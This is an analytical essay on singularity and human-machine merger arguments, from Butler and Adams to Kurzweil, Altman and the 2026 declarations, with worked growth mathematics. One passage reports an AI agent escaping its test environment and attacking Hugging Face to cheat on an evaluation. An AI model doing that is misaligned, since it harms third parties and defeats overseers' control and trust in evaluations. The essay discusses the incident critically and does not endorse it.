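# The Claim That Technology Must End in a Merger of Humans and Machines

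## What the merger story claims, step by step

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which technological change, usually driven by greater-than-human intelligence, goes beyond what humans can understand or control. Many of the writers who expect it also expect human minds to merge with machines, through implants, transfer of the mind to a computer, or ever closer everyday use. The best known is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who works on AI at Google. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that around 2045 people will extend their brains with "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud" and multiply their thinking power millions of times.

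Some of these writers do more than forecast. They hold that the merger, or at least the superhuman intelligence that leads to it, will come about whatever people choose. Usually they tell this as a story, but it can be restated as an argument in five steps:

1. Technological progress accelerates.
2. Several different technologies each lead to greater-than-human intelligence.
3. Competition makes it impossible for anyone to stop.
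4. Merging with machines is what then happens to humans, or is the only good thing that can happen to them.
5. Therefore the future is a merged humanity.

### The argument in Altman's "The Merge"

Nearly all of this appears in *The Merge*, a short 2017 blog post by Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He reports that most guesses in Silicon Valley put the merger between 2025 and 2075. He thought it had begun a few years before he wrote the post, because phones and social media feeds already steered what people did and felt.

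Near the end of the post, Altman argues that progress will accelerate. He writes that hardware is improving exponentially, that the number of clever people working on AI is growing exponentially too, and that "double exponential functions get away from you fast." He uses the term loosely. If computing power grows as e^(at) and the workforce as e^(bt), and progress depends on their product, then progress grows as e^((a+b)t), which is faster than either alone but still ordinary exponential growth. In a double exponential, such as e^(e^t), the growth rate also rises exponentially. Altman does describe a feedback loop that might raise the rate: people build more computing power and run AI on it, and the AI works out how to build better chips. Whether such a loop speeds growth up or only keeps it going depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last.

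For the second step, Altman names superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces, and says of each that it "is going to happen". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had made a similar argument from several routes in the 1990s. All three of Altman's routes lead to greater intelligence, but genetic enhancement involves no machine to merge with. It would produce more intelligent biological humans, and in his opening paragraph Altman treats "a genetically enhanced species" as something that might surpass humans instead of merging with them.

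The claim that nobody can stop the process is hedged ("This probably cannot be stopped"), and he bases it on the idea that any scientific advance the laws of physics permit eventually arrives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated that idea more carefully in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His "Technological Completion Conjecture" holds that as long as research and development do not effectively stop, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom also named two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult even for an endless effort, or people might never develop it even though research continued elsewhere. He added that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it. A society could learn how to wire healthy brains to computers and then reserve the operation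 for paralysed patients. So even if the conjecture is true, it shows only that merger will become possible.

Most versions of the story support the third step by pointing to rivalry between developers, which Altman's post does not mention. This reason comes from Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the danger and feared it. Every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage, Vinge wrote, that banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first." Unlike the appeal to the laws of physics, this is a claim about what people will do, and it bears directly on Bostrom's point about use. The full argument therefore combines reasons from different sources, and finding Altman's reason weak does not answer Vinge's.

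In the post, Altman presents merger as one of two possible outcomes and calls it "probably our best-case scenario". He argues that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, because only one can be, so everyone should want to be on a single team. The other outcome is that humans turn out to be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system) and then fade into a side branch of evolution. He also allows that humanity might destroy itself before either happens.

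The fourth step has two versions, and only one of them leads to the fifth. Kurzweil predicts that present trends will culminate in people joining their brains to AI. If he is right, a merged humanity follows. Altman recommends merging as the best outcome. If it is the best outcome, people should aim for it, but it doesn't follow that they will get it unless humanity tends to get what is best for it, and Altman gives no argument for that. He ends by asking for worldwide coordination, which makes sense only if the outcome is still open. Vinge's position was much the same. He thought the most one could ask for was that humans "would become their own successors", and he listed physical extinction among the other possibilities.

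### Four things "singularity" can mean

Part of the story's persuasive force comes from its central word, which different writers use for different events. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature. One of them, the inflexion point at which growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down, is close to the opposite of a runaway. He found three main groups:

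- *Accelerating change*: technology grows exponentially or faster, and society changes with it. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns belongs here.
- *Intelligence explosion*: machines cleverer than people design machines cleverer still, in a loop. The statistician I. J. Good described this in 1965.
- *Prediction horizon*: once greater-than-human minds exist, present-day humans can no longer foresee what happens. This is the meaning most closely associated with Vinge.

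Kurzweil's latest book gives "Singularity" a fourth meaning, the merger itself, in which people expand their intelligence by joining it to AI. He says he uses the word as a metaphor and does not expect rates of change to become infinite.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted singularity thinking into the same three schools and wrote that their modest claims support one another, but their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends the historical trend in computer chips to the year 2099 assumes that progress keeps to its old curve after machines overtake people, which an intelligence explosion would rule out. They also assume that the world of 2099 is foreseeable, which contradicts the idea of a prediction horizon. Kurzweil's forecast is open to this objection because it dates and describes a merger that comes well after AI has passed human ability. He grants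 that people cannot comprehend the change with their present intelligence, but expects them to enhance their minds quickly enough to keep up. He would presumably reply that the horizon therefore moves, but this reply assumes that the merger will happen.

The word "singularity" still had more than one meaning in 2026. When Altman declared in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity", Fortune (2026) defined the word as the point at which AI surpasses humans, while Zahn (2026), in the ABC News report *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, defined it as the point at which the technology can improve itself. Neither event is a merger, so a reader could agree with Altman in both senses and still reject the fourth step.

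It is more useful here to classify accounts by outcome than by mechanism. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) argued that careful accounts all combine acceleration, a break in history and superintelligence (an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds), but describe two very different scenarios. The superintelligence is either artificial and separate from humanity, or posthuman, the product of human biology joined with technology. Each of Altman's two endings matches one of these scenarios, and his first three steps give no reason to expect one over the other.

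### From chatbots to uploading

"Merger" has at least as wide a range of meanings. Altman writes that it could mean plugging electrodes into brains, or that "we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot." Several other distinct proposals fall between these two or outside that range.

The loosest form of merger is intelligence amplification, which means raising human ability with tools and networks outside the body instead of building a separate artificial mind. Vinge thought in 1993 that it was already under way, mostly unnoticed by the people doing it. He gave the example of a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation, who together could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence. His suggestions for going further included chess tournaments open to teams of humans and computers.

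Brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain, write signals into it, or both, are a closer connection. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech*, Altman told reporters that he would not "sew something to my brain", but would like to think a question and have ChatGPT respond, perhaps through a read-only link. He has since co-founded a company in the field, Merge Labs. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced OpenAI's backing and gave the company's long-term mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". The interfaces Kurzweil predicts would go much further than a read-only link, because the added neurons in the cloud would do part of the person's thinking.

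A later step is the gradual replacement of brain parts by artificial ones, and the last is uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer. As Bostrom describes it, microscopes would scan a preserved brain slice by slice in great detail. Software would then reconstruct the network of neurons from the images and combine it with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and a powerful computer would run the result. If this worked, the mind would exist as software, with its memories and personality, and could live in a robot body or a virtual world. It could also be copied in minutes or hours, so one skilled worker might become a very large workforce.

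Altman uses one word for both loose and tight forms of merger, which makes the story ambiguous. The claim that merger has already begun is plausible for the loose forms, because people rely on machines all day. But the claim that merger would save humanity from conflict with a rival species requires a tighter form, because a person and a chatbot who are close friends are still two parties whose interests can diverge. Phones and news feeds support only the first, weaker claim, though the shared word makes them seem to support the conclusion that humans and machines would be a single team.

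### Inevitable or probable

The claim that the merger is inevitable draws on an older idea, technological determinism, which holds that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. The sociologists MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) divide this idea into two theories in *Introductory essay*, which opens their collection on the social shaping of technology. The first is that technology changes because science advances, or by a logic of its own, independently of what society wants. The second is that technological change determines how people live. They accept the second as partly true, since technology plainly affects social life, but only as one cause among many. They reject the first, and also think it harmful because it focuses people on adapting to new technology instead of shaping it.

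Altman's post contains both a theory of technology, that science eventually does whatever physics allows, and a theory of society, that "our phones control us." Vinge's third step is less purely determinist, because in his argument human competitiveness drives technology forward. People make the choices, but he denies that any one person or government can change the result by choosing differently.

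An outcome can be inevitable in this sense and still be uncertain. Suppose an asteroid may or may not hit the Earth, and no one can deflect it. The impact is uncertain, but human choices can't affect it. Vinge sees the Singularity the same way. He concedes that it might never happen, for instance because single neurons compute far more than researchers believe and hardware stalls before it can match a brain. "But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," Vinge writes. His only doubt is whether it is feasible, not whether people might decide against it.

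In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025), two political scientists at Georgetown University, examine the certainty of predictions about AI. They use "transformationalists" for people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks) to transform society. Strong transformationalists regard the transformation as inevitable, and weak ones regard it as probable. Fisher and Severini put Vinge, Kurzweil and Altman in the strong camp and Bostrom in the weak one. They base Altman's placement on an essay from 2021. In his 2017 post he wavers, writing "probably" about whether anyone can stop the process but not about whether superhuman AI will arrive.

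The strong view carries a much heavier burden of proof. Fisher and Severini argue that anyone who thinks AGI is on the horizon has to hold that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that the historical process stays much the same over the long run, and that technology will keep advancing exponentially. The weak transformationalist has to find these claims likely, while the strong one has to be sure of all of them. Their argument covers only AGI's effect on society. Someone who says that a merger is inevitable must also be sure of the fourth step.

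Belief in inevitability can also help to make itself true. If companies and governments are convinced that AGI is coming regardless, each has a reason to get there first. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. The third step could then still be true, but partly because people believed it, and it would depend on beliefs that could change.

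The argument depends least on its first step, acceleration, although that step gets the most attention. Sandberg gives a simple model in which human intelligence stays constant at X while machine intelligence grows in a straight line, Y = a + bt. Machines still overtake people, at time (X − a)/b, without any acceleration. If the first step fails, the date is later, perhaps much later, but the rest of the argument can stand. The second step needs only one of its routes to produce greater-than-human intelligence. But if that route is AI running on its own, with no good way of connecting it to a brain, the first three steps are all satisfied and merger is even further off.

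The conclusion requires steps two, three and four to be true, and it may be far from inevitable even if each step is likely. Suppose someone gives each of the three an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold. The chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. That is the most the argument can contribute to the probability of a merger. The overall probability could be higher, because a merger might still come about in some way the argument does not describe.

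## Earlier versions, from Samuel Butler to the declarations of 2026

Writers had put most of these steps together long before anyone built an electronic computer. Their versions differ in what drives the change, whether they set a date, and most of all how they end. Some end in merger and others in succession, in which machines or posthumans replace humans as the dominant form of intelligence.

### Machines as the next dominant species

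In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, an Englishman who had been reading Charles Darwin and later became a novelist. *Darwin Among the Machines* applied the theory of evolution to machinery, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection. He argued that machines evolve because people keep and improve the ones that serve them best. Butler compared the simple lever with the engines of the Great Eastern, a giant steamship, and found the advance enormous beside "the slow progress of the animal and vegetable kingdom."

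People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and Butler thought this power would do for machines what intellect had done for humans. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He set no date, but called the outcome "simply a question of time".

Butler described a mild kind of succession, in which humans would be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. The machines would treat people well because machines could not reproduce without human help. Butler joked that courtship and marriage between steam engines still seemed very remote. But he saw that human safety depended on machines needing people, and that people had an interest in ending that need, since they already used machines to make other machines.

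The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine at once. Butler adds that if anyone objects that this is impossible, the objection proves that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". This is an early and rather weak form of the claim that nobody can stop the process. A society that cannot give up all its machines depends on them, but it also depends on wheat without being governed by it. A society can also depend on machinery in general and still refuse one particular kind.

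According to Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*, Butler later included the letter in his novel *Erewhon* (1872) as the chapter "Book of the Machines", and Darwin took offence. The novel's imaginary country has got rid of its advanced machinery for fear that machines would overtake and succeed humans. Butler also presents the opposite case, a loose sort of merger in which machines are extra limbs of the human body and people advance along with them.

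### Henry Adams calculates a date

The American historian Henry Adams thought he could measure how fast machines were gaining, which Butler had no way of doing. Fisher and Severini recount that Adams used the doubling rate of coal extraction in 1904 to derive a "Law of Acceleration", and later extended it to human thought. The extension appears in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay dated 1 January 1909 and printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*.

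Adams borrowed the idea of a phase from physical chemistry. Warming water stays liquid until it reaches a certain temperature, then turns to steam. Adams treated thought as a substance that behaves the same way. He argued that each natural force people master strengthens the pull of the others, so thought speeds up until it enters a new phase. As evidence of this acceleration, he estimated that society's power, by any physical measure such as horsepower, was a thousand times greater in 1900 than in 1800, or about ten doublings.

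He then assumed that the average motion of each phase is the square of the one before. With illustrative values of 6, 36 and 1,296 for the first three phases, the fourth would be 1,296², or about 1.7 million, which on his graph was as good as "a straight line to infinity." To find how long each phase lasts, he ran the rule the other way and took square roots:

- Religious phase: 90,000 years, ending in 1600.
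- Mechanical phase: √90,000 = 300 years, ending in 1900.
- Electric phase: √300, which he put at about 17.5 years, ending in 1917.
- Ethereal phase: √17.5, or about 4 years, ending in 1921.

At that point thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities". Adams also tried extending the mechanical phase by a century, to 400 years. The next two phases then last 20 and about 4.5 years, and the end comes in "about 2025". Fisher and Severini give this date as his outer limit.

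The arithmetic behind Adams's 1909 forecast is unsound, although its date looks impressively close to the declarations of 2026. The square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the electric phase would last 60 months, or five years, and the ethereal phase about eight months. History would then have ended in 1905, before Adams wrote the essay. The rule also has no end point. Repeated square roots approach one, not zero, so the ethereal phase should be followed by phases of about 2 years, 1.4 years and so on without end, each longer than a year. Adams chose to stop the series in 1921, though he did say that he was guessing "merely for the amusement of guessing".

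Adams thought the same acceleration could lead to two outcomes, neither of them merger or succession. Thought might settle into a very long stationary period, as the philosopher John Stuart Mill had foreseen, or people might gain control of cosmic forces, with consequences as surprising as the change from water to vapour.

### Joining brains to machines and to each other

The physicist J. D. Bernal was the first of these writers to describe a full merger. Like Butler, he began by comparing speeds, arguing in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929) that human control over the environment grows so much faster than evolution changes the body that people will eventually have to redesign themselves. He saw clothes and spectacles as existing additions to the body, and thought the decisive step would be to put the foreign object inside living tissue.

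He expected this to start with an accident. An eminent physiologist breaks his neck and has to choose between his body and his life. Surgeons keep his brain alive with a supply of fresh blood, as experimenters had already done with a dog, and attach its nerves to apparatus that sends and receives signals. In time this becomes the normal second half of a life. People spend 60 to 120 years in an ordinary body, with time for dancing, poetry and love-making. Then the brain moves into a short rigid cylinder with an artificial heart, lungs and digestion. It has mechanical senses and limbs, which it can swap as needed.

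Bernal reasoned that if a surgeon could connect a nerve to an electrical device, he could also connect it to another person's brain, by wire or by radio. He thought such links would become permanent and produce compound minds, which would outlive their members by replacing each one who died. He believed synthetic parts would eventually replace brain cells too, without interrupting consciousness.

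Bernal himself raised the objection that responsive machines outside an unaltered body might give people all the control they need. He replied that an altered man, even if he performed worse than a healthy one, would be better off than a dead one, and that human physiology would sooner or later limit progress. The first reply gives only the dying a reason to change, and the second assumes that the best machine has a human brain inside it. That assumption was natural in 1929, when no machine could do much that resembled thinking, but it leaves out the machines that worry later writers, which need no human brain.

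Bernal was less certain than Butler. He gave his scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance" and set no date. A newspaper report, *The Man of the Future*, called his book "briskly dogmatic", which is hard to reconcile with those odds. He also doubted that everyone would change. Scientists and people who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the population, might transform themselves and leave the rest behind. Such a split was hard while science recruited its talent from the whole population and scientists felt that they belonged to humanity, but Bernal expected both obstacles to weaken. The altered might then reduce the numbers of the unaltered in self-defence, or move into space and leave the Earth as "a human zoo" whose inhabitants do not know what it is. By the time ordinary people noticed, it would be too late for them to do anything. Only a minority would therefore merge with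 machines, and they would succeed everyone else.

The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin also expected minds to join, but by a different route. In *The Formation of the Noosphere* (1947), he described a layer of thought, the "noosphere", forming around the planet. He argued that as population grows on a globe of fixed size and communications improve, people press closer together and think more collectively. He also argued that machines take over manual work and free people for research, and he read unemployment as a sign that this was happening. He saw radio, television and the new electronic computers as parts of a "super-Brain".

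Bernal wanted to put machines into the human body, but Teilhard thought humans had succeeded because they kept their tools outside it. He argued that other animals had turned their own limbs into tools, such as pincers and hooves, and become trapped in specialised forms, while humans stayed flexible. He foresaw people merging with one another, connected by machines.

Teilhard de Chardin argued that growing unanimity must have a limit, because "Every cone has an apex." This limit would be a focal point of shared reflection, which might take several million years to reach. Consciousness would then escape from space and time. He had already named this culmination the Omega Point in *The Atomism of Spirit* (1941), describing it as a state of supreme consciousness and union. Fisher and Severini note that later singularity writers echo his ideas and may have inherited some of them directly.

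Teilhard's defence of inevitability is subtler than Butler's. He says that humanity moves towards union "both freely and ineluctably". One free person may wander, but humanity, through the free choices of everyone together, "will always end by finding its road." Crowds are often more predictable than individuals, but the argument works only if there is one road that free people will want to take once they see it. Teilhard assumes this in his image of the cone and doesn't prove it. He also thought that the two great power blocs of 1947 were bound to coalesce in some way. The Soviet bloc later broke up, and no united world followed.

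### From partner to successor

Once computers could do some intellectual work by themselves, storytellers had to decide whether the human partner would remain necessary. J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, thought the human would not, but his *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) proposed a partnership as close as that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can reproduce without the other. He had kept a record of his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on preparation, such as finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He admitted that one person was an inadequate sample, but the record suggested a division of labour in which computers would do the clerical work and people would set goals, form hypotheses and judge the results.

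Licklider called the symbiosis of humans and computers "probably not the ultimate paradigm". He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980. That left about five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 years to use it, though he added that "The 15 may be 10 or 500".

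Licklider's order of events is the reverse of Kurzweil's. Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level first and humans to merge with it afterwards to keep up, while Licklider expected close cooperation to come first and to end once machines could do the work alone. Karpathy (2023), in *Licklider 1960*, also reads the essay as a case for a stage that may be temporary but lasts long enough to be worth thinking through. On this view, close cooperation between people and computers is not evidence of a coming merger, because we would also expect it shortly before machines took over the work.

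I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which leaves out the partnership. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so for Good the explosion followed from the definition. Gizmodo published a description of this argument as "a simple and elegant proof", but it has a gap, because the definition compares the machine with any one person, while large teams design computers. A machine could outdo every individual engineer and still achieve less than the industry as a whole.

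Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. He expected human intelligence to be "left far behind" rather than joined with the machine's. The machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He still wanted it built soon, and Roanoke College quotes his statement that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Butler had made a similar forecast but drawn the opposite conclusion.

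The roboticist Hans Moravec took up Butler's evolutionary argument but dropped its reassurance that machines would go on needing people. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from his book *Mind Children*, describes learning as a faster kind of evolution. Genes improve by blind trial and error over billions of years, while a nervous system can learn within one lifetime. Culture goes further, because it stores knowledge outside both genes and brains. In the book, Moravec points out that culture still depends on biological humans, and predicts that machines will "sooner or later" manage their own maintenance, reproduction and improvement. Culture can then pass from one generation of machines to the next without people. Butler thought that machines would no longer need to be kind to people once this happened.

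In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) sees the boundary between biological and postbiological intelligence beginning to dissolve, according to the publisher's description. A fuller version of the description says he expected machines to equal humans within forty years, by 2028, in perceiving and acting as well as in reasoning. The title suggests succession, with machines as humanity's children, but the book also describes moving a human mind into a machine. Rasmus, who reviewed the book, took its theme to be an "almost inconceivable integration of people and their technology." Moravec could hold both views because he regarded the machines as descendants, which makes being replaced by them look less like a defeat.

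### The declarations of 2026

In 2026 several technology leaders went from forecasting the singularity to announcing that it had begun. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects their statements. Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity." Altman agreed in July. In August Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors that the world had entered it "as of January 1st." Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind more cautiously placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity."

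They mean fast progress driven by AI. The Collisons called the word "fuzzy and perhaps overworked" in the same letter, and the evidence Stripe gave Fortune is commercial. New sign-ups rose 50 percent in a year, and the number of companies formed through its incorporation service more than doubled. The median new customer in 2026 was earning 50 percent more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage. These figures show people starting businesses faster, and an analysis of census data that Kahn cites finds that the growth is in one-person firms, apparently because AI agents do work that once required employees. A person running a company with AI agents fits Licklider's symbiosis quite well, and the arrangement doesn't require a machine cleverer than its user.

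Clark's claim is stronger. His definition, which he took from Vinge, is the moment when AI speeds up science to a pace that humans struggle to follow. Kahn's best example is mathematics. In October OpenAI posted 722 papers, written by an unreleased model and addressing more than 370 outstanding problems, and mathematicians may need months or years to understand them all. In 1960 Licklider's example of machine reasoning was a program that proved geometry theorems at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students. In mathematics, the interim stage Licklider described may be ending.

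In the declarations, as Kahn reports them, no one claims that people have merged with machines or are about to. Kahn treats merger as a "twist" that Kurzweil added to Vinge's idea, and separately reports that Musk and Altman have spoken of it as an eventual necessity because it is the only hope of controlling superintelligent machines. They see merger as a future response to the singularity.

Some people reject even the claim about the present. Musk repeated his announcement in July, replying to a post about recent advances, including an incident in which an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, to cheat on an evaluation. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech, said this was not the singularity, because the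 AI was still pursuing a task that humans had set, could not sustain itself, and stopped when OpenAI shut it down. Jackson's test is close to Moravec's, which is whether machines can carry on without people. The events of 2026 can fail that test and still pass Clark's, which is the speed of science.

Altman's use of "singularity" makes the claim especially hard to test. As Quiroz-Gutierrez explains, Altman's 2025 post "The Gentle Singularity" describes a gradual change in which each new ability soon becomes routine. Kurzweil's singularity involves an unmistakable break, so observers could tell whether it had happened. If the change is gradual, any new ability can count as a further sign of it, and an ordinary day is no evidence against it.

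On 1 May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them." In *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) compares this with Altman's earlier statements and finds the reassurance hard to believe. In 2017 Altman wrote that humans would be the first species "to design our own descendants." In 2016 he told The New Yorker that the "full-on-crazy version" of the merger was uploading brains to the cloud, and added, "I'd love that." Torres also reports that Altman signed up with Nectome, a company that proposed to preserve brains for uploading.

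The two positions conflict less than Torres suggests. In 2017 Altman did not want machines to replace people either, and he recommended the merger as a way to avoid that. The positions differ on the relation between person and machine. Someone who uses a tool remains separate from it, so the May statement describes at most the loosest kind of merger, the kind Licklider had in mind. It also expresses what one company wants, whereas in the 2017 post Altman predicted what would happen whatever anyone wanted. A company can sincerely aim to build tools while its chief executive expects entities to arrive anyway. Altman's support for Merge Labs suggests that he has not given up on a closer connection.

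Torres also argues that uploaded minds would be so different from biological people that they would be a new species, and that the rich would not let everyone else join. The evidence for the second claim, gated communities and private bunkers, shows that the rich like to live apart, but it is little help in estimating what uploading would cost. Still, if only some people merged, Bernal's problem would return, with people divided by wealth instead of scientific temperament.

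### What stays the same and what changes

Nearly every version rests on the observation that something people make changes faster than people do. Butler compared engines with animals and plants, Bernal compared control of the environment with the evolution of the body, and Moravec compared culture with genes. The observation is correct, but it supports a prediction about intelligence only if the thing changing is intelligence. Watches improved faster than mammals for centuries without becoming more intelligent, and Adams's thousandfold increase was in physical power. The evidence from 2026 is better in this respect because proving theorems is intellectual work.

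These writers drew their details from the technology of their day. Butler had steam engines, Adams had the dynamo and the ether (a supposed medium for light that physicists later abandoned), Bernal had surgery and wireless, and Moravec had robots. The endings they predicted did not follow from the technology in the same way. Predictions of succession appear in 1863 and again in 1988, with predictions of merger in between, and Licklider expected both, one after the other, from the same machines. The writers' advice varied just as much, from Butler's call to destroy the machines to Good's wish to build them sooner.

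Butler and Bernal gave no dates, and Teilhard allowed millions of years. Writers who dated a decisive change usually put it within a working lifetime: 12 years ahead for Adams, at most 35 for Good and 40 for Moravec. The first two dates passed without the event, and Moravec's is two years away. Adams's method was unsound, and a missed date is evidence against the method that produced it. But a missed date is much weaker evidence about whether the event will ever happen, which depends on whether progress follows a curve that someone can extend.

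## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil believes that progress follows a curve that people can extend. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that every evolutionary process uses the more capable methods from one stage to create the next, and therefore speeds up exponentially. His main example is computers. Engineers designed the first ones on paper and assembled them by hand, but later engineers used computers to work out many details of the next model. He also applies the law to living things, because DNA gave evolution a record of earlier results to build on.

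The law describes the growth of "order", which Kurzweil (2004) defines in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* as information that fits a purpose. Doubling the size of a data file adds no order, and a simple theory may have more of it than a complicated one. Kurzweil gives no unit for order, so he uses things people can count as evidence, above all the calculations per second that a dollar buys.

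Kurzweil also estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He seems to apply each decade's final rate to the whole decade, which gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800 years. Both figures assume that the rate doubles in every decade of the century.

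### A chain of S-curves

Kurzweil thinks each technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then very fast, then levelling off as it nears its limit. He counts five basic methods of computing, which he calls paradigms: electromechanical calculators like those in the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He plotted 49 machines from across the twentieth century and found that speed per dollar kept rising through every change of method. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the fifth paradigm. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

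Kurzweil argues that a new technology usually arrives in time to replace a maturing one, because the approaching limits create pressure to find a successor and research money follows. In the 1950s, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they couldn't make them any smaller and still hold a vacuum. By then, transistors already had a strong market in portable radios.

This argument answers critics who point out that a particular technology is near its limit. But a chain of S-curves is exponential only if new technologies keep arriving at regular intervals and keep raising the limit by a similar factor. Suppose each technology arrives 20 years after the last and has a limit a thousand times higher. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so the chain doubles every two years. If the next technology takes 40 years to arrive, or raises the limit only about thirtyfold, growth slows to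 one doubling every four years. Five paradigms give only four changeovers from which to infer that the pattern will continue.

Kurzweil also considers the objection that growth runs out of resources, as rabbits in Australia eventually run out of food and space. He replies that an evolutionary process draws on two resources that are "relatively unbounded": the order it has already built up and the variety of its surroundings, which for technology means human ingenuity and changing markets. But knowledge can become harder to add to even though it does not run out, and his reply does not address this.

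### The six epochs

The law covers much more than computers. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, divides the history of the universe into six epochs, each of which uses the information-processing methods of the one before to create something new:

1. *Physics and chemistry*: atoms and molecules hold information in their structure.
2. *Biology*: DNA stores the design of living things.
3. *Brains*: animals store and process information in patterns of neurons.
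4. *Technology*: people store it in the design of hardware and software.
5. *Merger*: human intelligence joins with human technology.
6. *The universe wakes up*: intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises matter and energy for computation.

In Kurzweil's scheme, the Singularity begins with the fifth epoch. His 2024 book places humanity in the fourth and expects the fifth to begin when an AI passes the Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell them apart. He expects people to then start connecting the upper layers of their brains to the cloud in the 2030s. But a machine can pass a Turing test without being connected to a brain, so the epoch of merger could begin before any human has merged with a machine.

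The first four epochs are history and the last two are forecasts, and the history gives little reason to expect a merger. DNA produced brains rather than joining with them as an equal partner, and the faster learning then took place in brains. Kurzweil himself writes that the pace became too fast for evolution through DNA and "moved on to human-created technology." If the pattern is that each stage creates a faster one, where further progress then takes place, the natural fifth epoch is technology that improves itself, with humans carrying on beside it as bacteria carry on beside animals. That outcome is closer to Moravec's succession than to Kurzweil's merger.

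### Exponential, double exponential and hyperbolic growth

Progress can accelerate in several ways, and only some of them lead to a date at which the curve becomes infinite. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book, works through the main cases. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V the computing power that a dollar buys. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to power, dW/dt = c₂V. Combining the two, and writing k for c₁c₂, gives:

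dW/dt = kW, so W = W₀e^(kt)

W₀ is the amount of knowledge at the start. This is exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time, (ln 2)/k.

Kurzweil then adds money. As computers become more useful, people spend more on developing them, and he assumes that this spending also grows exponentially, as e^(ct). Knowledge now grows in proportion to computing power multiplied by spending:

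dW/dt = ke^(ct)W, so W = W₀ exp[(k/c)(e^(ct) − 1)]

This is double exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially. W doubles faster and faster but is still finite at every date. Kurzweil's 2001 essay gets the formula wrong. The printed version has the form (B^t)^t, which equals B^(t²), so its growth rate rises only linearly. The 2005 version is a true double exponential.

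In the third case, knowledge grows in proportion to its own square, as it might if every discovery could be combined with every other:

dW/dt = kW²

Dividing both sides by W² and integrating gives 1/W₀ − 1/W = kt, and therefore:

W = W₀/(1 − kW₀t)

At t = 1/(kW₀) the denominator reaches zero and W becomes infinite. In this kind of growth, called hyperbolic, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, just as 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … never adds up to more than 100.

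The three cases in the table each start at 1 and grow at first by 1 percent a year. In the double exponential case, spending grows by 2 percent a year.

| Years elapsed | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 90 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 99 | 2.7 | 22.7 | 100 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 24.4 | infinite |
| 200 | 7.4 | about 435 billion | no value |

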